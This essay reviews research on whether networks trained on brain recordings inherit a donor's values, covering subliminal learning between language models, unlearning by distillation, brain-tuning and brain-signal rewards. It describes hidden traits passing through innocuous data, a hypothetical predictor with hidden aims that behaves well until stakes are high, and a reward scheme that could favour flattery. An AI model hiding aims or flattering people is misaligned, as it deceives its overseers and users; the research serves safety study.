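Some people think the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the system has the right preferences. One online argument about uploading uses the example of three systems that pursue goals: a neural network, a program written by hand, and something that came together by chance. If all three have the same preferences and are equally capable, they will probably do similar things. On this view, a model that predicts brain scans may be enough if engineers can extract the donor's preferences from it, and they don't need to emulate the rest of her mind.

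Vanessa Kosoy has a more precise version of this idea, called superimitation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she defines it as taking an agent's policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. In her full proposal, something broader than outward behaviour can take the place of the policy, which would leave room for information about what happens inside the brain.

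The difference between a superimitator and a copy is easiest to see when people make mistakes. If an honest man puts a lost wallet in his coat and forgets about it, a perfect copy of him will forget wallets as often as he does. A superimitator would infer that he wanted to return the wallet, and would return it. Brain recordings could be especially useful here, because behaviour alone may not show whether he forgot the wallet or decided to keep it. If his brain activity shows no sign that he thought about the wallet again, forgetting is the more plausible explanation.

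This requires a reliable way to infer someone's goals. Kosoy suggests looking for a goal that is simple to describe and that the agent's behaviour serves well. Requiring simplicity excludes trick answers such as "behave exactly as this man behaves", which fits everything he does but takes as long to describe as his behaviour. The method should work better the more its subject acts like an agent, and it would not work for a rock, which has no particular goal.

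Kosoy points out that the method also faces a dilemma. She expects that an agent's goals can be inferred perfectly only if it already pursues them perfectly, in which case nobody could improve on it. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more effectively. She suggests giving the superimitator an advantage such as faster computing hardware, but how to infer the goals remains an open problem. Her first conjecture about when behaviour determines an agent's goals was false as stated, though other versions may be true. The full proposal, now called Computational Superimitation, is still informal.

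A more basic objection, from a commenter on the online argument, is that people don't have well-defined preferences. Fitting human data to a model that assumes they do could produce a system that pursues a distorted version of what someone wanted. An exact upload avoids the problem because it can reflect on its own confused wishes as the donor would. Some preferences also refer to the person who has them. Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems himself for thousands of years. A machine that just wanted someone to solve them would not share his goal, and one that wanted to solve them itself would have the same kind of goal but might compete with him.

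Trustworthiness also requires that a system be well understood, and shared preferences would not ensure this. Two people who want the same thing can usually guess how the other will pursue it. An alien optimiser might pursue the donor's goals by methods she would never have considered, and the people around it would have no experience with anything similar to help them predict what it would do.

### What each side would expect to see

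Stimulation experiments could help show whether a model has copied the mechanism that produces brain activity. When Vinograd and colleagues repeatedly stimulated certain neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus, activity built up from pulse to pulse. Researchers could train an autoregressive model only on undisturbed activity from the same neurons, then apply the same pulses to the model. If accurate prediction tends to copy the mechanism, the model's activity should build up in the same way, and models that predict ordinary activity better should also predict the effects of stimulation better. If accurate prediction tends to produce models that work differently from the brain, a model could predict ordinary activity very well and still be badly wrong about the effects of the pulses. People who think such models would share the brain's preferences would be more interested in whether the model had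 also copied the mouse's motivation to fight.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano asks whether a language model gives better answers when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly or when it predicts a person reasoning about the story step by step. To the extent that the second works better, some of the model's ability comes from steps it learned from people. With recordings of a donor's brain, a similar test could compare predicting her choice directly with simulating her deliberation first. If the model has copied how she deliberates, the simulation should help most with unfamiliar choices. An alien predictor should gain little from it, and might do worse as its errors accumulated.

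Researchers could also train several networks of different designs on the same person's brain activity. If predicting the brain requires copying it, then as the networks become more accurate, they should agree more closely with one another and with the person in new situations. Agreement among the networks alone would not show that they had copied the brain, because they could all have learned the same non-human shortcut.

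Researchers could distinguish a copy from a superimitator by testing whether the model repeats the donor's mistakes. Both should adapt to changes that affect her goals, for instance by taking a found wallet elsewhere when the lost-property desk has closed. But the copy should forget errands about as often as she does, while the superimitator should rarely forget one that matters to her.

The hypothesis of a predictor with hidden aims is much harder to test. The pessimist argues that there may be no safe way to find out what it implies about behaviour, because such a predictor, like a con man, would behave well until the stakes were high enough. This could be true, but then good behaviour in small tests is hardly any evidence against the hypothesis, and its supporters need some other reason to believe it.

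Even the other experiments would be hard to interpret in a real brain. If a model responded wrongly to a pulse, it might work differently from the brain, or the recordings might have missed neurons it needed. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* proposes practising on artificial networks first, by giving a student network noisy, incomplete readings of a teacher network's internal state. Researchers could then compare the student with a teacher whose every connection they can inspect.

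## Experiments in which the copied system is fully known

Researchers cannot inspect a donor's brain to check which of her motives a student network has acquired. When the teacher is an artificial network, they can give it a trait on purpose and then look for that trait in the student. Simulated neurons and planets offer a similar advantage, because the researchers wrote the rules the student is supposed to discover.

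### A preference passed on through numbers

Language models can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student is a second copy of the same model that never received the instruction. In some cases, it names cats as its favourite animal much more often after this training than before.

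Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher model had learned to count the letters in words, and the student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. A modified version of the experiment raised it by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent, still far below the teacher's 97.6 per cent.

If brain recordings worked like these lists, they could carry much more of a donor's character than anyone can see in them. A bookkeeper's honesty might leave a trace in her brain's responses to a sitcom, and a network trained on those responses could acquire it without any recordings of her being tempted to act dishonestly. This would answer the objection that recordings rarely include the situations that test a person's character.

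### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the way networks learn. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change in them, d. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then change by approximately Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student trains to match these outputs with squared error, its first step is:

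student's step = αJᵀJd

Here α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the student's direction with the teacher's, one multiplies the matching entries of the two changes and adds up the results:

d · (αJᵀJd) = α|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative, which means the student cannot be moving away from the teacher. On any input, learning to match the teacher's outputs either moves the student's parameters partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait or, if Jd is zero, has no effect.

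A network with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its liking for cats equals a, and its tendency to write the number 87 equals a + b. Both parameters start at zero in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to like cats raises a to 1, which also raises its tendency to write 87 to 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's tendency to write 87. Gradient descent adjusts both parameters equally, so both end at 0.5 and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats.

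If a student's tendency to write 87 instead equals b − a, it has to raise b to 0.5 and lower a to −0.5 to match the teacher, so it ends up disliking cats. In a large network, the starting parameters determine how each parameter affects each output, so two networks with the same design but different starting parameters can differ as these two students do.

The calculation covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student, which had the same starting parameters, saw only images of random noise and trained to match the teacher's three meaningless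 outputs.

Over 100 repetitions, the students recognised an average of 55.3 per cent of real digits, compared with about 10 per cent expected from guessing. The two directions agreed on 78 per cent of training steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent. The students still matched the meaningless outputs just as well, so nobody could have told from the training loss which students had learned to recognise digits.

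### Students with a different start

Researchers disagree about how strict the condition is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families as teachers and students, and varied the starting parameters separately from the order of the training data. Each control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median gain in those cases.

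| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither (both Pythia models) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, more often than chance would explain, so transfer does not strictly require models to share starting parameters. Sharing them made a great difference in Pythia but less in OLMo, where models that shared only their starting parameters had a median gain of 2.1 points and models that shared only their training texts had a median gain of 3.4. The largest gains between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it got worse at ordinary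 language.

A shared start isn't enough for transfer either. Early in a Pythia model's training, transfer to an identical copy was weak even though the teacher already had a strong preference for the animal, but it rose sharply later. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately.

Other experiments in which the teacher and student were different models produced little or no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues tested preferences for three animals in both directions between an OLMo and a Qwen model and found no transfer. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs, the Qwen student named dogs in 5.2 per cent of its answers, down from 10.1 per cent. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* didn't pass to a model from another family.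 In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama student trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80 per cent of its answers and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

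Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9 per cent when the instructions were blank, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while training all the parameters of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to context is still a poor sign for trustworthiness, which requires a trait to hold in new situations.

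Transfer also depends on how much information the data contains. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of the teacher's numbers. Preferences then passed between many different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities partly reveal the preference. Although the text never mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as in the original model. When the team excluded animal names from the training loss, transfer dropped sharply between identical models and almost disappeared between a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student.

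### The starting point of a brain

A donor's brain and an artificial network do not share a starting point. The brain's nearest equivalent to starting parameters is the wiring and chemistry that genes and early development produce. A network starts with random numbers or with parameters from earlier training on text, sound or video. Nothing in the network corresponds to a particular synapse, so there is no way to compare the directions in which the two sets of parameters move. The gradient argument therefore gives no reason to expect a donor's hidden traits to pass to the network. Emulation does not depend on this argument, because an emulation's makers copy the brain's structure directly.

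*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests an explanation that makes transfer from a brain to a model slightly more plausible. In this explanation, teacher and student must share whatever internal structures link a preference to a shift in the numbers. If training doesn't naturally produce such structures, networks can share them only by starting out very similar, but a shared start would matter less if similar data produced similar structures. A language model has learned from text by people who live in much the same world as the donor, so it might share some of the donor's associations, such as the one between theft and shame.

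Such associations would help mostly with traits that are meaningfully connected to the data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that influence through ordinary language carries over to other models more readily than influence through numbers. Brain recordings of someone watching a film are more like language than like numbers, since they reflect what she understood and felt. A network trained on them might well learn that she disapproves of a thief on the screen, but it is much less likely to acquire her resistance to bribery if that resistance has no visible effect on how she watches films.

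A trace could also be as simple as how often a teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, 40–92 per cent of the transfer remained. In OLMo models, only 5–36 per cent remained. Similarly, a person's character might affect the average activity of some brain region. But preparing TRIBE v2's data gives every session the same average and spread, which would erase such a trace.

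Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern when one brain model trains another. Developers who are short of recordings might use an existing model to simulate more, then train a copy of that model on the simulated recordings. The two networks would share a starting point, so the copy could inherit quirks that the first model did not learn from any donor.

### Abilities that the teacher does not show

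Language models often have abilities their developers would prefer to remove. Existing "unlearning" methods tend to only suppress an ability, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a suppressed ability passes to a student model that learns only from the suppressed model's outputs.

The researchers first trained two models with 100 million parameters each, one on English and Korean and the other, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, so from their outputs neither seemed to know Korean. When each student was then trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the one that had started as the bilingual model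 relearned the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic experiment gave the same pattern, with addition and subtraction as the abilities the models kept and multiplication and division as the hidden ones.

Developers have no oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three standard unlearning methods. In each case, they suppressed the ability in a trained model and used that model to teach a student with random starting parameters. The students relearned the ability more slowly than their teachers did, though one method worked less well for arithmetic.

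Suppose a donor had a violent temper when he was young and has learned to control it. An emulation would reproduce whatever remains of the temper, which might return under stress. A network that started from random parameters would probably not acquire the temper unless his recordings showed it. This would make the network safer than an emulation in one respect, but it might also lack some of his virtues. For example, if he would be brave in a crisis but has never faced one, the network may not acquire his courage.

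The analogy is weak in one respect, because Lee and colleagues trained their students only on outputs, whereas brain recordings measure some of what happens inside the teacher. A man who controls his temper may behave exactly like a man who doesn't get angry, but their brain activity may differ. Whether a network trained on his brain activity acquires the temper depends on what the recordings cover and how much of that the training objective rewards the network for reproducing.

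The bilingual student is a more direct warning about fine-tuning an existing language model on brain recordings. Such a model could learn to match a donor of good character closely and still keep dispositions it had acquired from text, just as the student kept its Korean. Starting from random parameters would avoid this, but would also lose the knowledge that makes a language model useful.

Lee and colleagues found a compromise, which was to mix random noise into the suppressed model's parameters and then train it to match the outputs it gave before the noise was added. More noise made hidden abilities harder to recover but made this training take longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80 per cent of the computation. The method also worked for knowledge relevant to weapons in a model with about two billion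 parameters, although the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. All these experiments concern knowledge and skills, so expecting the same result for a temper or a sense of duty is an extrapolation.

### Recording only part of a system

Researchers who train a language model on another's outputs can collect as many as they like. Brain recordings leave out most of the teacher's state, which can mislead a student even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose researchers record unit x of a network but not unit z, and the two follow these rules:

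x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + z(t)

z(t+1) = 0.9z(t)

By itself, x loses half its activity at every step. The more persistent unit is z, which keeps 90 per cent. If z happens to equal 0.4x at the beginning of every recording, it remains at 0.4x throughout, and the recorded activity follows a simpler rule:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)

A student that learns this rule predicts the recordings perfectly, but its persistence comes from x instead of z. The mistake appears when researchers give x an extra pulse. After five steps, 3 per cent of the pulse remains in the real network (0.5⁵) and 59 per cent in the student (0.9⁵). If x were a patch of cortex and z a drive in the hypothalamus, the student's anger would be in the cortex. A drug that silenced the hypothalamus would calm the donor, but the student would have no corresponding part for the drug to act on.

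Recording z, stimulating x, or finding occasions when x and z vary independently would help correct the student, but more recordings of the same kind would not. Vinograd and colleagues used stimulation this way in the mouse hypothalamus.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) analyses an idealised case in which researchers know the equations that govern a network's overall activity and exactly how each recorded neuron relates to that activity. Their reconstruction can still differ greatly from the true activity if they record only a very small share of the neurons. In practice, researchers would also have to estimate how each neuron relates to the overall activity from noisy data.

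Inferring the unrecorded variables may not be enough to copy a system either. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations use four variables to describe how a neuron fires, of which voltage is the easiest to record. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained only on the current entering a simulated neuron and the resulting voltage. A model could recover the other three variables without recovering the rules by which they change. Similarly, a network trained on a person's brain activity might correctly represent how angry she is now but be wrong about what would calm her.

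Information about wiring can help a model recover how a circuit works. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose circuits were known, including the connections from one group of neurons to another. A model without wiring information largely missed these connections. It reproduced the second group's activity using loops within that group, which the simulated fish did not have. Another model received a map of which neurons in the first group connected to which in the second, but not how strong the connections were. It recovered their relative strengths and which ones excite or inhibit.

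The researchers then pushed both models into an extreme state and watched them settle. The model with the map followed the simulated fish closely, while the model without it oscillated in ways the fish did not. This is good evidence that wiring data can help a model learn the right mechanism, though it comes from one simulated circuit.

A wiring map is useful because it greatly reduces the number of unknown connection strengths. A thousand neurons could have about a million connections, but if each neuron connects to only ten others, a map leaves only 10,000 strengths to estimate and rules out many false explanations. The result supports the suggestion by Mineault and colleagues to combine brain activity with a connectome, though mapping the wiring would bring back much of the expense of emulation.

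### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can learn the wrong rules even from a complete record of what matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

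The team then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. It did poorly, although a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have found this easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. When the team searched for a formula that summarised its answers, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

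Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet kept to a regular ellipse, and a network could predict its path without representing any force, much as astronomers did before Newton. The test also depends on fine-tuning, which might miss something the network had learned. Still, the network's errors were systematic. In a broader test, it often treated solar systems in nearly the same state as different, and ones in very different states as alike.

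In an experiment with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks had kept enough information about the board to determine which moves could come next, but had not kept all the other details accurately.

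A model trained on brain activity could merge two motives in the same way. If being honest out of concern and being honest out of fear usually lead to similar brain activity, a network can treat them as one motive and still predict brain activity almost as accurately.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* applies the orbit result to neuroscience. It warns that a transformer trained on recordings of the motor cortex might predict firing rates accurately without revealing what the circuit computes. The commentary is mainly about scientific explanation, which is separate from inheritance because an exact copy of a brain would behave as the donor does even if researchers didn't understand it. A model that has learned a patchwork of rules that work only for familiar inputs might not behave as the donor does when the inputs are unfamiliar.

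A network's design affects how well it learns the underlying structure of a system. In a simple test with an imaginary object moving along a line, recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, consistently learned that structure better than transformers did. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after researchers had built his laws of motion into it. Researchers might similarly build a partial wiring diagram of the brain into a network trained on brain activity, but neuroscientists have no equally exact laws of motivation to build in.

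### Traits that a human donor might pass on

Nearly every condition that helped transfer in these experiments is less favorable when the teacher is a human brain. The brain and the network have different starting points and different architectures. Recordings of individual neurons also cover only a tiny fraction of the brain. Minnick and colleagues used recordings of up to 1,998 neurons, which is about one in 35,000 of the neurons in a mouse brain and would be about one in 43 million of those in a human brain. fMRI covers far more tissue, but each measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

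A network can still learn traits that show clearly in the recordings, even without a shared starting point. For example, it can learn that a donor responds strongly to faces, or that cruelty on the screen upsets her, because mistakes about these traits make its predictions worse. It is less likely to learn how she balances her own interests against a stranger's unless researchers record her making such choices.

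The artificial teachers also had much simpler traits than a person's motives. A model that names cats as its favourite animal has a preference in a limited sense, but nobody tested whether it would make an effort to help a cat or stop once the cat was safe. A closer test would use a teacher that acts to meet a changing need, such as a simulated animal that looks for food when its energy runs low. Researchers could record a small share of its internal units while it was well fed, train a student on those recordings, and test whether the student looked for food when its own energy ran low.

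## What has transferred when networks were trained on brain data

Researchers have trained artificial networks on brain recordings for about a decade, mostly to make them better at recognising images or understanding speech. A network may improve just from extra practice on the same pictures or stories, so the more careful studies include a control network trained on scrambled recordings, which still look like brain activity but no longer match what the person saw or heard. Some also train a network on data from another artificial network, to test whether the benefit depends on anything specifically human in the brain data.

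### Vision

Image classifiers often fail when someone alters a picture in ways that people barely notice. An adversarial attack is an alteration designed to make the network fail. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to make classifiers sturdier with recordings from mice. They showed the mice natural images and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Because the responses were very noisy, they first trained a model to predict them, then used its predictions to calculate how similarly the mouse brain responds to the two images in each of millions of pairs. Finally, they trained classifiers with an added penalty:

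loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the network's similarities and the mouse's)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The resulting classifiers coped better with noisy images and with adversarial attacks.

*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes a network that learned to classify images and to predict activity in a macaque's primary visual cortex at the same time. It handled distorted images better than a network trained only to classify, although neither had seen such distortions in training. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Dapello and colleagues that trained networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of macaque vision. Those networks became harder to fool, and their internal activity and behaviour became more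 like people's.

In a 2023 paper, Li and several co-authors proposed a simple explanation for part of the benefit. They found that the networks trained on mouse data relied more on the coarse features of an image and less on fine detail, and that blurring images beforehand also gave some protection. The networks did acquire a way of seeing from the mice, but this has little to do with what a mouse wants, and engineers could have achieved some of the same effect with a blur filter.

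### Speech and language

Much of the recent work on language comes from Mariya Toneva's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. The group uses brain-tuning, which fine-tunes an existing model to predict people's brain activity as they listen to stories or do something similarly natural. Brain-tuning changes the speech model itself, whereas TRIBE v2 keeps the models that process sound and text frozen.

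In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three speech models, each with about 90 million parameters, on fMRI recordings from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They trained a separate copy of each model for each person, then tested how well each copy's internal activity predicted brain responses to a story kept out of training. In the brain regions that process meaning, two of the models improved by about 30 per cent. The third, Whisper, did not improve significantly. Control models trained on fMRI recordings in the wrong order did worse than untuned models.

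The team also examined what the predictions relied on. Speech models often predict activity in language regions from simple properties of the sound, such as which speech sounds follow one another. The researchers removed one such property from a model's internal activity and measured how much its predictions suffered:

R = 100 × (B − B′) / B

B and B′ are the scores before and after the removal. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, R is 60, meaning that 60 per cent of the model's original score depended on that property. Brain-tuning lowered R in the language regions for all three models, including Whisper.

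The tuned models also did better on practical tasks, such as identifying words and transcribing speech. The exception was recognising a speaker's emotion, the task closest to human feeling. One model improved slightly at it, and the other two got slightly worse. This is weak evidence about whether brain data can convey emotion, because the task depends heavily on tone of voice and most of the recordings used for tuning came from brain regions that process meaning.

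Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned one speech model on brain recordings from three people, about 16 hours each. The tuned model needed only about a fifth as much data from new people to predict their brain activity as well as the original model did. With all the data, it scored up to 50 per cent higher than the original. Its predictions were also better for 16 people in a separate study who had heard a different story.

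For comparison, the researchers tuned the same speech model on the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model that learned from text, but this did not improve predictions of brain activity as much. On the two practical tasks they tested, which concerned speech sounds and types of sentence, the brain-tuned model matched the Llama-tuned one only with the larger amounts of data. For these tasks, tuning on Llama 2 worked at least as well as tuning on the brain activity of three people.

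*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used a stricter control. Tuning a model on correctly matched fMRI raised its prediction score by 0.0356. The study also tested recordings shifted by 7 to 55 hours of scanning time, which kept the signal's natural rhythm but paired it with the wrong stimulus. Tuning on the shifted recordings left the model 0.0733 below a matched control, with worse predictions in 996 of 1,000 brain areas. This is strong evidence that the gain comes from how the brain responds to particular stimuli, since general features of fMRI signals did not help.

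Another model from Toneva's group also tries to capture differences between people. Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, trained it on about 234 hours of fMRI from six people watching *Friends*, using only the soundtrack as input. For each region of the brain, its prediction has two parts:

predicted response = shared response + this person's deviation

The model predicts a new audience's average response from the shared part and the average deviation of the original six people. In tests on 324 new listeners, it predicted activity in auditory and language regions better overall than the much larger TRIBE v2, though TRIBE v2 had to run without pictures. A version of the model without brain-tuning was about 60 per cent as accurate as the full one.

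Ten minutes of recordings from a new listener were enough to adjust the deviation for that person and improve the predictions. The gains were largest in the higher language regions, where people differ most, so some of what distinguishes one person's brain activity from another's can pass to a model. However, the design allows each person only 15 patterns of deviation per region, compared with 100 shared patterns. These 15 cover 29 per cent of the differences between the six people's activity patterns and the shared ones, and a version with twice as many did not predict new data any better. If a person's values show up in the other 71 per cent, the model cannot represent them, and its training does not reward doing so.

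Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried the opposite of brain-tuning. They trained three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama) to keep predicting words well while making their internal activity as useless as possible for predicting a reader's fMRI recordings. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in random order. On more than 200 language tests, the models made less predictive of brain activity generally did worse than the controls. For GPT-2, the difference was just short of statistical significance on one set of recordings (p = 0.055), and the results on the other set were inconsistent.

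Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need to align with the brain to be good at language, but their experiment does not quite establish this. The information that helps predict a reader's brain activity is largely about the text, such as its grammar and meaning. A model forced to discard that information would get worse at language even if resembling a brain had no value in itself. They also mention the hope that brain-aligned models might be safer and more trustworthy, but they tested only linguistic skills such as grammar, meaning and reasoning.

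In her essay *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva warns that a model can predict brain activity well for the wrong reasons. Her group found that models trained only on written text could predict activity in the auditory cortex. Longer written words usually contain more speech sounds, and the models were using word length as a substitute for the number of sounds. When the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

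The group noticed this shortcut because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A shortcut would be harder to spot in regions involved in moral judgement. For example, cruelty in films often comes with shouting, so a model might predict a viewer's distress from the volume of the voices and miss her distress at a quiet betrayal.

### Moral judgement

Karpov and colleagues came closest to testing whether brain data can convey values. They used an existing fMRI dataset in which volunteers read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. They fine-tuned four language models, with 108 to 864 million parameters, to predict this brain activity, to answer questions from the "commonsense" part of the ETHICS benchmark, or to do both. These questions ask whether an action is wrong, so guessing gets about half of them right.

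The table shows average accuracy on the test questions, with the number of training runs in brackets.

| Model | Trained on ETHICS only | Trained on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (7) | 57.0% (35) |
| BERT-large | 59.2% (16) | 62.0% (28) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (18) | 80.6% (4) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (3) | 52.9% (9) |

With brain data added, two models were slightly more accurate and the other two were less accurate. Accuracy varied too much between runs for the small gains to be meaningful. Karpov and colleagues report that individual runs of RoBERTa with fMRI ranged from 53 to 91 per cent. They could not improve on ETHICS training by adding fMRI or by using fMRI alone.

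The models also did not become better at predicting the volunteers' brain activity. After training on both kinds of data, the correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.271 to 0.273 in DeBERTa, but fell from 0.217 to 0.213 in BERT-large and from 0.173 to 0.156 in RoBERTa. Regions that process vision served as a control, because training on moral judgements should not improve predictions there. The models predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in the visual regions.

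So the brain data added nothing measurable. But this doesn't show that brain data cannot influence a model's moral judgements, because the models barely learned from the recordings. A fair test would first train a model to predict people's brain activity during moral judgement clearly better than before, then check whether its verdicts had changed. Karpov and colleagues think this will take larger datasets and better fine-tuning methods. The progress with speech since then makes that plausible, though moral dilemmas may not produce brain responses as strong and predictable as those that stories produce in the auditory cortex.

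Even a clear success on ETHICS would concern only the ability to judge, which a fraudster can have too.

### Choices

A model can also learn from people's choices. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a large Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialised psychological models did. Although the fine-tuning used no brain data, the model's internal activity also became better at predicting fMRI recordings, so by this measure it became more brain-like.

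Critics doubt that Centaur makes these predictions in a human way. Xie and Zhu argue that it may just extend the pattern of a person's earlier choices, using little information about the task. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to give one particular answer, but Centaur's answers often still resembled the choices people had made under the original instructions. If such a model predicts that a bookkeeper will refuse a bribe, it may do so only because she refused the last three. That might be a good prediction, but we couldn't tell from it whether the model had acquired her reason for refusing.

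Very few studies have combined choices with brain data. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) describes such research as limited and cites as an exception a study by Aquino and colleagues, who used recordings from electrodes inside the cingulate cortex to guide a model in a decision-making task. This region helps evaluate the results of actions, so it is closer to motivation than the auditory cortex is.

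### Brain signals as a reward

Donoso works at a Swiss neurotechnology company, and his paper proposes two ways to use brain data to train large AI models. The first, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), extends the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the model then trains to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In RLHB, the raters wear an EEG cap or lie in an fMRI scanner while they judge the answers, and their brain activity also contributes to the reward.

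In Donoso's formula, training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r is the predicted rating. B is a number calculated from activity in brain regions that respond to value, such as the ventral striatum, and α sets how much it counts. The last term, with weight β, discourages the model from drifting too far from the original model. In that term, π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave.

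Suppose a man asks whether his essay is any good. A rater gives a flattering answer 1.0 and a candid one 0.8, but the rater's brain signal is 0.2 for the flattering answer and 0.7 for the candid one. If α is 0.5 and the last term is the same for both, the flattering answer scores 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the candid one scores 0.8 + 0.35 = 1.15, so training would favour candour. If α is 0.2, the scores are 1.04 and 0.94, and training would favour flattery. The brain signal could also be higher for flattery, since the ventral striatum may respond more to it. The method would then reinforce a preference that the rater, on reflection, had tried to overrule.

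Raters can judge only a small fraction of the answers a model produces in training, so B would usually have to come from another network that predicts the raters' brain activity. Donoso suggests early experiments could use existing brain models, possibly including TRIBE v2. But TRIBE v2 was trained on the brain activity of people watching films and listening to podcasts, and it is much less accurate in deep regions such as the striatum. Donoso acknowledges that existing models may not have learned the signals RLHB needs, and expects researchers will eventually have to collect new recordings.

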